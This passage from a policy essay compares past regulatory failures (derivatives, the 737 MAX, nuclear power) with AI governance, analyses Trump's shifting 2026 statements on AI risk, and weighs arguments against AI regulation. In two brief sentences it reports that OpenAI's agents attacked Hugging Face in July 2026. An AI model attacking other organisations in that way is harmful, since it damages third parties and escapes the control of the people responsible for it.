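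Their best argument was legal. A futures contract made off an exchange could be unenforceable, so even a hint that private derivatives might count as futures put trillions of dollars of existing deals in doubt. The U.S. Treasury Department complained of a "shadow of regulatory uncertainty". This was a serious worry, but Congress could have confirmed that existing contracts were valid and still let the CFTC require reserves and reporting. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, pointed out at the time that by the Treasury's argument, "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market".

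That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It had built up derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to organize a rescue by 14 firms. This was the kind of danger Born had in mind, but a few weeks later Congress barred the CFTC from acting for six months. Born left office in 1999. In December 2000 the Commodity Futures Modernization Act removed over-the-counter derivatives from the CFTC's jurisdiction and overrode the state gambling laws that might have applied to them.

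The face value of these contracts, which is the sum used to calculate payments, grew from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. The contracts themselves were then worth about $20 trillion, by the 3% rule of thumb in the CFTC's 1998 release. The insurer AIG had sold $79 billion of protection against losses on risky mortgage securities without setting aside reserves. When it could not meet its obligations, the government committed more than $180 billion to save it.

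The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash, called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Born was one of its ten members, and only the six Democratic appointees endorsed its conclusions (Hennessey, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission op-ed*). In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011) argued that American deregulation could not be the main explanation, because large banks also failed across Europe, in many cases under stricter rules. They put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble. A fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed the government's own role in mortgage lending and wanted to reduce or end it, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2011).

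The strong European evidence makes it unlikely that Born's proposal would have prevented the housing crash. But the three dissenters themselves attributed AIG's failure partly to ineffective regulation. A reserve requirement would have limited how much protection AIG could sell. A reporting rule would have let officials see who owed what to whom, which the New York Fed was still trying to find out a month before Lehman Brothers collapsed.

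The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also found that regulators often had power and "chose not to use it". The Federal Reserve could have set standards for mortgage lending under a 1994 law, but its leaders preferred to let the market regulate itself. Federal banking agencies also preempted state regulators who were trying to stop abusive loans. A federal AI law that overrides state laws would likewise leave no regulator in charge unless a working federal rule replaced them.

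### Checks delegated to the manufacturer

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat farther forward and tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without the pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly if that sensor was faulty.

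By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. These employees were supposed to exercise their judgment for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

Boeing had a strong reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training to fly the MAX. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation, in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the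 test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

Boeing's original design let the MCAS software move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees, but during flight testing the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software's use to lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

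In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure. By December its analysis suggested that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

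Boeing's concealment explains the FAA's ignorance before the first crash, but not its decision afterward, when it had the analysis in hand.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA. The FAA must itself review the assumptions behind critical new features and approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The law also penalizes managers who pressure those employees. Congress still let manufacturers' employees do work for the FAA, probably because ending the practice would have been so expensive. The FAA's acting head had told Congress that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2024 an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees, such as through their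 pay. Auditors hired by AI firms would face a similar temptation to go easy on the companies that pay them.

### Too much restraint

Nuclear power shows that a regulator can also do harm by being too strict. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fuels that pollute the air. If American rules made reactors needlessly expensive, utilities burned more coal instead, and people died from the smoke. Peltzman saw the same kind of hidden harm in drug approval.

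The physicist Bernard Cohen made the case against the regulators in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He calculated that new requirements raised the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41% and the piping by 50% over the 1970s. Builders often had to tear out finished work because the rules changed during construction, and each delay added interest on their loans. The process remained slow long afterward. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its application for design approval, and the NRC took about six years to certify the design.

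There is also good evidence that regulation was only one cause of the rising costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the costs of American plants item by item. "Soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia ran about $20 billion over budget even though the NRC had licensed them in 2012, before the main construction began. The builders had started with incomplete designs, and their main contractor went bankrupt.

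Regulation did cause some of the soft costs, though, since some of those supervisors were there to document compliance. South Korea built reactors at falling cost under rules modeled largely on American ones, which suggests that constantly changing requirements and one-off designs raised American costs more than high standards did. The NRC's real failure was that it probably caused a substantial minority of the increase. Its legal duty was to prevent reactor accidents, so it never had to count the deaths from the coal that utilities burned instead. Splitting up the AEC removed the pressure to approve unsafe reactors, but it also left the NRC with little incentive to help safe ones get built.

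Congress tried to correct this with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the Senate passed 88–2. The act tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, cuts fees for advanced reactor applicants and sets deadlines for some reviews. It also gives the agency new tools to strengthen its workforce, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. Critics such as Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists feared a return to promoting nuclear power. The new mission alone does not recreate the AEC, because the NRC still doesn't develop reactors. A greater threat to its independence came in 2025, when President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and then fired one of its commissioners.

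### Was it capture?

Critics often blame weak oversight on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favor the interests of the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of this idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Governments can do things for a firm that it cannot do for itself, such as keeping out competitors or holding up prices. Stigler noted that the federal airline regulator had not admitted any new major carriers since 1938.

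Industries usually win fights over regulation because each company has more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and benefit 100 million people by $20 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company would spend millions on lobbyists to stop it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to fight for $20.

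Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), complained that people often infer capture from a bad outcome. They asked for three kinds of evidence: a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry's interest, and action by the industry intended to cause that shift. Without evidence of such action, the regulator may have been mistaken or have done what voters wanted.

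By this standard, the case that industry captured the MMS is weaker than it first appears. In the agency's most notorious scandal, staff took gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with industry contacts, but Carrigan notes that these employees collected royalties and did not inspect rigs. Politicians of both parties also wanted more drilling. Between 1982 and 1995, agency officials testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation, but they testified at only one in the 14 years before the spill. In March 2010, the share of Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment was 15 percentage points larger than the share who put the environment first. Industry did help to block safety rules, so there was probably some capture, but the agency was also doing roughly what elected politicians asked.

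The failure to regulate derivatives had similarly mixed causes. The financial industry spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis, yet Greenspan seems to have sincerely believed that markets would police themselves. Deception explains more of the 737 MAX failure than capture does, at least before the first crash. The right remedy depends on the cause. Rules against officials taking industry jobs may help with capture, but they don't address a sincere belief that regulation is unnecessary or voters' desire for cheap fuel.

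### How far the cases carry over to AI

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about capture in AI governance. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and nine mentioned their control of information. These answers are a useful list of things to watch, but expert concern falls well short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss asked for.

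In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell later examined whether drug-style approval would suit AI. They saw several problems, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about the harms. Boeing changed MCAS on the 737 MAX after assessing it, and an AI developer can likewise retrain a model or give it new tools after evaluators have tested it, so an approval that defined the product as the first version would soon be out of date. The FAA at least had established standards for flight controls, but nobody has an equivalent for the behavior of a frontier model.

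The nuclear comparison is also weaker because the AEC ran its own laboratories and test reactors, so it knew roughly as much as the companies did. AI firms hold most of the expertise in frontier AI, which would put a new regulator closer to the position of the MMS. The AEC also had to coax utilities into building reactors, while AI developers need no encouragement to build. Officials may still regulate them leniently for fear of falling behind China, much as the AEC feared falling behind the Soviet Union.

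Requiring firms to hold capital or insurance, a remedy from financial regulation, would only partly work for AI. Reserves can cover losses that money can repair, so the requirement might help with fraud or a limited cyberattack, but it would not help much after an engineered pandemic.

Excessive caution could do as much harm with AI as with reactors if it delayed medical research or better defenses against hackers. Some mistakes would be easier to reverse with AI, since a developer can release a delayed model the day a rule changes, while a utility needs years to build a canceled reactor. But an AI license would be easier to evade than a reactor license, because a company can download a model.

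The ratings below are judgments. The regulator lacked legal force only in the derivatives case, so a strong statute on AI would not be enough by itself. The NRC passes nearly every test even though it imposed needless costs, because the tests measure how well a rule restrains an industry, not whether the restraint is justified.

| Failure | Legal force | Coverage | Information | Expertise and money | Speed | Independence |
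|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC and reactor safety | Pass | Pass | Partial | Pass | Partial | Fail |
| MMS and offshore drilling | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| CFTC and derivatives after 2000 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partial | Fail | Fail |
| FAA and the 737 MAX | Pass | Pass | Fail | Partial | Fail | Partial |
| NRC and reactor costs, before 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

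## How much does the character of a leader matter?

Some of these failures might have gone differently under other leaders. Lewis Strauss had the power to delay the Detroit reactor, and Alan Greenspan had the power to tighten mortgage lending. But leaders also get credit and blame for events they did not cause, so the first question is whether individual leaders make any difference.

### What happens when a leader dies

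Comparing economic growth under different leaders doesn't settle how much a leader's character matters, because a change in the economy may have caused the change of leader. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that voters are less likely to re-elect American presidents during recessions, and that coups are less likely when growth is good.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Such deaths have little to do with the previous year's economy, so the timing of the change of leader is close to random. The economists left out assassinations, which may follow unrest. They gathered data on every national leader since World War II and matched it with international growth figures, according to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*. That gave them 57 deaths with enough data to compare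 growth in the five years before and the five years after.

They tested whether growth shifted, in either direction, by more than it normally does from one period to the next, and found that it did. Averaging the changes would have hidden this effect, because some countries lose a good leader and others a bad one, so the gains and losses would cancel out. Their results imply that leaders' contributions to annual growth have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, according to *Leader Value Added* (2020), a follow-up by the economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings. After five years, a leader one standard deviation better than average would leave the economy nearly 8% larger than an average leader would.

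The effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face the fewest constraints. Jones and Olken could not detect an effect in democracies. Their later study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compared successful and failed assassination attempts, treating the outcome as a matter of luck. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an attempt failed.

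It is much harder to say which leaders are good. Easterly and Pennings tried to measure each leader's contribution separately and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. Someone can reasonably believe that leaders matter and still have little idea whether a particular president helped or hurt.

None of this research is about technology, and growth is a crude measure of a leader. A president could decide whether dangerous products reach the market without changing the growth rate. Few democratic leaders died in office during the period, so a modest effect could also have gone undetected. But leaders matter more in autocracies than in democracies because they have the most influence where the fewest people can stop them, and this probably applies to AI policy too. Without a general law on frontier AI, most federal policy on it has come from orders a president can issue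 alone, so the president's own views probably matter more for AI than for most domestic questions.

### Predicting presidents from their character

The political scientist James David Barber thought voters could predict how a president would behave. In *The Presidential Character* (1972) he sorted presidents by how much energy they put into the job and whether they seemed to enjoy it. "Active-positive" presidents such as Franklin Roosevelt and Kennedy worked hard, enjoyed it and learned from mistakes. "Passive-positive" ones such as Taft wanted people to like them, and "passive-negative" ones such as Coolidge served out of duty.

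Barber worried most about "active-negative" presidents, who worked hard without enjoying it and clung to failing policies when challenged. His examples included Woodrow Wilson, who refused to compromise with the Senate over the League of Nations, and Lyndon Johnson in Vietnam. He put Richard Nixon in this group and warned that Nixon might also cling to a failing policy. The Watergate scandal then made his book famous.

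One successful forecast is weak evidence for a theory, though. Barber classified most of his presidents after he knew how their presidencies had ended, so a failure could easily have influenced the label. The categories are also loose. Barber called Eisenhower passive-negative, but Fred Greenstein used Eisenhower's private papers in *The Hidden-Hand Presidency* (1982) to argue that Eisenhower worked hard behind the scenes. Barber considered Jimmy Carter active-positive, but voters removed him after one term.

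A rival school thinks a president's situation explains most of what he does. Richard Neustadt argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that presidents can command very little and have to bargain for the rest. In *The Politicized Presidency* (1985), Terry Moe observed that presidents with very different temperaments all pull decisions into the White House and appoint loyalists, because the public holds them responsible for far more than they control. Nixon's environmental record fits this view well. He had little personal interest in the subject, but he created the EPA and signed the Clean Air Act in 1970, when public concern was high and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely election rival, had made pollution his cause.

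If the institutional view is right, another president in the same position would have done roughly the same thing. Nobody can test this directly, but for some decisions there is good evidence about what the alternatives were.

### Kennedy, Cuba and the test ban

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, recommended bombing the sites. Kennedy instead ordered a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Air Force, told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich.

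On October 27 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had expected to retaliate against such an attack, but he held off. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would quietly remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months. Most of the president's advisers had opposed an open trade, and he kept the arrangement secret from several of them. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Americans learned only decades later that Soviet forces there had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

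Kennedy had also helped to cause the crisis, by sponsoring a failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 and then a campaign of sabotage. But his judgment probably mattered a great deal in those two weeks, because he had to decide within days, he had sole command, and experienced people were urging him to attack. Nixon, who had narrowly lost the 1960 election to him, later wrote that after the failed invasion he had advised Kennedy to find a legal justification and invade. If Nixon had been president, an attack on the missile sites would have been more likely, though not certain.

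The crisis made both leaders more eager to reduce the danger. Talks on banning nuclear tests had been stuck on inspections, because underground explosions can look like earthquakes and the Soviet Union would allow only two or three inspections a year. In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. The negotiators finished in under two weeks by leaving out underground tests. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance.

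To win over the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy promised to pursue an energetic underground testing program and to stay ready to resume the banned tests if the Soviets cheated. The Senate approved the treaty 80–19 in September. The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before.

Another president would probably have reached an agreement similar to the 1963 test ban treaty, perhaps a few years later. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and parents were already alarmed about radioactive strontium in milk. The treaty came in 1963 partly because Khrushchev now wanted a deal. Kennedy's character seems to explain much of how the Cuban missile crisis ended, but less of the treaty, which followed years of preparation and public pressure.

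### Nixon and biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons entirely and limit its research to defense. The country had been developing them since World War II and had stocks of anthrax and other agents. Three months later he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

Nixon was an unlikely person to do this, and Barber's theory would not have predicted it. The decision came out of an orderly review. In March 1968 nerve gas from an Army test in Utah had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep, and Congress began asking questions about chemical and biological weapons together. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a study, which took the government about six months. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew national security adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that the weapons added little to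 America's nuclear deterrent because they were slow to act and their effects depended on the weather. They were also cheap, so poorer countries might learn from American research how to threaten the United States. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of retaliating in kind.

Nixon's reputation may have mattered more than his character. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon put the military argument this way: "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." He also wanted good publicity while protesters were attacking him over Vietnam. Hubert Humphrey, his opponent in 1968, had long supported arms control and would probably have cut the biological weapons program too. But Nixon could overrule the Joint Chiefs more easily than Humphrey could have, because his record as an anticommunist protected him from the charge of weakness.

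Nixon's decision led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in which countries promised not to develop or stockpile such weapons. The treaty had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a much larger program, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Even in the United States, Nixon's order was not fully carried out. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that the agency should have destroyed.

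The renunciation was still worthwhile, since it removed American stocks and discouraged other countries from starting programs. But Nixon gave up a weapon he considered nearly useless. A president who thinks a technology will decide which country dominates the century has a much stronger reason to keep it.

### What Trump has said about AI risk

Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight in January 2025, at the start of his second term. He did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Before then, Anthropic's Mythos had unsettled the White House enough for officials to consider reviewing models before release, as Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*. Trump had also called off a planned signing in May.

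On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. The next day, in Ireland, Trump told reporters that "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for warning of things he said wouldn't happen, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026).

On September 14 he went much further, posting that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, ABC News reports. Meanwhile, senior officials had been meeting almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

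Before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping on September 24, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject of AI guardrails "exactly where it is", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At the end of the month, Trump invited technology executives to the White House to sign a voluntary safety pact he called "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

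On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

Republicans lost both houses of Congress on November 3. In an interview broadcast five days later, Trump discussed the defeat and said of AI, "I don't mind guardrails," so long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

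On November 19 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. "We oppose any form of robust regulation," he added, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

The last two statements conflict less than they seem to, because someone can accept a few light safeguards and still reject robust regulation, and Trump has never defined "guardrails". Both statements are harder to reconcile with the posts of September 14, because a hoax would not require any safeguards.

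### Why the position moves

One explanation is that Trump responds to events. The White House considered oversight after Mythos appeared, and he became more open to safeguards after his party lost an election. But in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a more alarming event than the release of Mythos, and by September he was calling the danger a hoax. He may have been responding instead to the midterm campaign, in which he accused Democrats of stoking panic. If so, he responds more to electoral danger than to technical danger, and he could ignore a serious warning that came at a politically awkward time.

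Others emphasize access to the president. David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's AI adviser during his first year back in office, can still reach him directly. Basu reports that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews of new models after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in frontier AI. Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also had an outsized role in White House AI policy. On the day of the "hoax" posts, Trump called him during a live interview, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed.

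The White House rejects the suggestion that a few friends steer policy. Its spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions" and that his openness to technology leaders had widened America's lead. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who also wanted a slower pace, met Trump the week before the posts and evidently did not persuade him. Officials who favored guardrails also worked in the White House. Visitors seem to have the most influence when they recommend something Trump already likes.

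Huang's departure is a rough test, somewhat like the sudden deaths that Jones and Olken studied. By mid-November he had left Nvidia amid an alleged espionage scandal, and the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on advanced chips, as we would expect if Huang had been holding such rules back. But the scandal also strengthened members of Congress who wanted tighter controls, and Trump still opposed domestic regulation. Staff turnover makes the effect of Huang's departure even harder to judge. Susie Wiles had coordinated AI policy for eight months as chief of staff, and her departure was among the upheavals that left a "void", according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

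A third possibility is that Trump's preference has been fairly stable. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes him as an accelerationist from the start, someone who wants AI development to go as fast as possible. He has often accepted restraint when it is a personal arrangement that he controls. The June order and the September pact are both voluntary, and the task force has no stated powers. The claim that a strong president is a sufficient guardrail also fits this pattern.

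This explanation accounts for the most evidence, but it doesn't apply to every kind of AI policy. The new chip rule is formal and binding, and so was the June directive that blocked foreigners from two Anthropic models. Trump seems willing to use legal force to keep American technology from foreigners, but he seems to prefer deals on how safely American firms build it. It may also repeat Barber's mistake, because a preference inferred from past behavior will naturally fit that behavior. The explanation would be wrong if Trump signed a law that let an agency block an American company's model against his wishes.

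Circumstances would push any president partway in this direction. AI investment supports the stock market, and no president wants to be blamed for losing to China. Another Republican would probably have resisted licensing too, though perhaps without calling the risk a hoax. But Biden required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, so the choice of president made some difference. Two cases are too few to tell how much of that difference was due to party and how much to character.

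### Relying on one person

In an emergency lasting days, such as the Cuban missile crisis, the country has little choice but to rely on the president's judgment. Restraining an industry takes years, and even a fairly dependable commitment may not last that long. Suppose a president's personal arrangement with AI companies has a 90% chance of surviving any given three months. The chance that it survives eight such periods, roughly the rest of Trump's term, is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

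Personal control also changes how companies lobby. A firm that dislikes a personal arrangement has to persuade only one man, rather than the majority of Congress needed to amend a statute, so it will sensibly spend its effort on getting a meeting with him. Companies don't necessarily like this. By June 2026, shifts in White House policy had left some people in the industry yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

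On the six tests, a constraint that depends on the president's goodwill does well on speed but badly on legal force and independence. It can be worth having until a better one is in place, but a safety plan should not depend on it. Kennedy died six weeks after the test ban treaty took effect, and the treaty continued to bind his successors. By contrast, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day he returned to office.

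## Why do many American politicians oppose AI regulation, and how strong is their case?

Other politicians share Donald Trump's resistance to AI regulation. At an international summit in Paris in February 2025, weeks after Trump returned to office, Vice President J. D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025). But he denied that all safety concerns "go out the window", according to Hodges (2025) in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

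Vance, former White House adviser David Sacks, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and their allies rely on five main arguments, some much stronger than others.

### Losing to China

Trump, Cruz and Sacks have all argued that if American rules slow American companies, Chinese ones may build the most capable models first (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The United States would then lose a military and economic advantage without becoming any safer, they argue, because someone would build the dangerous systems anyway. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Cruz noted that the American and European economies were about the same size when the internet took off and that the American one is now about 50% larger, which he attributed partly to Washington's light regulation. But exchange rates and Europe's aging population also explain a good deal of that gap.

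In September 2026 Trump wrote that President Xi had just said China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. The rules mostly concern political content, so they are little evidence that China would hold back a dangerous model. They do suggest, though, that an AI industry can advance quickly even when it needs approval before release.

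The damage from an American rule would depend on how long it delayed companies. A six-month halt to training would use up most or all of the lead in cyber ability that the best closed models have over open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. A 60-day review before release would use up far less of that lead, because the developer could keep training its next model during the review. A rule that made developers guard their models against theft would protect the lead. So the China argument is a strong objection to a long halt that only the United States observes, but a weak one to testing and security rules.

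### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

Lawmakers who act early may regulate the wrong thing. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted systems by their use, such as hiring or policing. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. In August 2025 Sacks argued that "doomer" predictions had failed, because the leading models were improving at similar rates and none had pulled ahead and become superintelligent.

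The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British inquiry into the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

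Opponents of regulation emphasize how little is known about AI, while supporters are more concerned about the danger of waiting. Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wrote in September 2026 that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer", Solender reports. Leading the Future, an industry-backed campaign group that wants light national rules, also opposes delay. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC that lawmakers should act "now and urgently" because the technology was still in its "early innings". A light national law would be easier to pass before stricter rules became established.

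Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to look for signs that they were wrong. This favors rules on testing and incident reporting, which Congress could easily repeal and which would supply the missing knowledge. It counts against detailed technical requirements that might outlive their purpose, and also against allowing everything until there is more evidence, because nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model after its release.

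Sacks may have been right in 2025 that superintelligence was not imminent, but within a year Anthropic had held back Mythos and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Costs that favor the largest firms

In Paris, Vance said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Sacks was blunter in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

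The economic reasoning is sound, since a fixed compliance cost is a larger burden for a small developer than for a large one. If a safety law cost every developer $5 million a year, it would add about 0.01% to Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which was nearly $40 billion a year by late 2026. It would add 25% to the budget of a startup that spends $20 million a year.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence for the opponents' case. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites stopped using some outside technology suppliers, and that the market for those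 suppliers became 17% more concentrated.

A frontier AI law can exempt small firms, unlike the GDPR, which covered almost any business that handled Europeans' personal data. California's act puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption like this protects startups, but it helps less once a company grows large enough to threaten the leaders. Under a licensing system, that company might need a license just when it was ready to compete.

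The accusation against Anthropic is harder to assess, because a company can sincerely fear its product and still prefer rules that match what it already does. But if strict rules reliably protected the leading AI companies, OpenAI's executives should want them too. Instead, OpenAI's president has been one of the largest donors to the campaign for light regulation.

### Laws already on the books

Fraud and hiring discrimination are illegal with or without AI, and companies that sell defective products already face lawsuits. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises Vance for favoring "permissionless innovation", which lets companies try new things without first seeking approval. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the institute, has long argued that courts and existing agencies can deal with most of the resulting harms.

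He is largely right about familiar harms. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue the software company Workday under existing discrimination law, without Congress or California having to pass an AI law first. The applicant claimed that Workday's screening tools had rejected him because of his race, age and disability.

Existing law is much weaker against rare and very large harms. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally break into computers, so prosecutors would struggle to apply it when an AI agent breaks in without anyone intending it to. Lawsuits help little when a disaster is too large for a company to pay for, and no general federal law requires developers to test models for such dangers before release. So the argument supports a narrow law that fills these gaps, and is a good reason not to write new AI rules for everything else.

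### The price of delay

Trump predicted in the same September post that AI and data centers would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". The best version of this argument resembles Sam Peltzman's complaint about drug approval. If AI speeds up medicine, more people die with each month that AI is delayed.

To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 50,000 lives a year. If a review delayed its release by 60 days, about 8,200 people would die whom the model would have saved. Suppose the review also made an accident that would kill a million people less likely. Lowering the chance of that accident by one percentage point would save 10,000 lives on average, enough to justify the delay, while lowering it by half a point would save only 5,000, which is too few.

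Nobody can estimate the chance of such an accident to within half a percentage point, which is probably the main reason thoughtful people disagree about licensing. The example is also somewhat unfair to the regulator. Researchers could keep using older models during the review, so the delay would cause only the deaths that the new model's improvements would have prevented.

### Which objections a better law could answer

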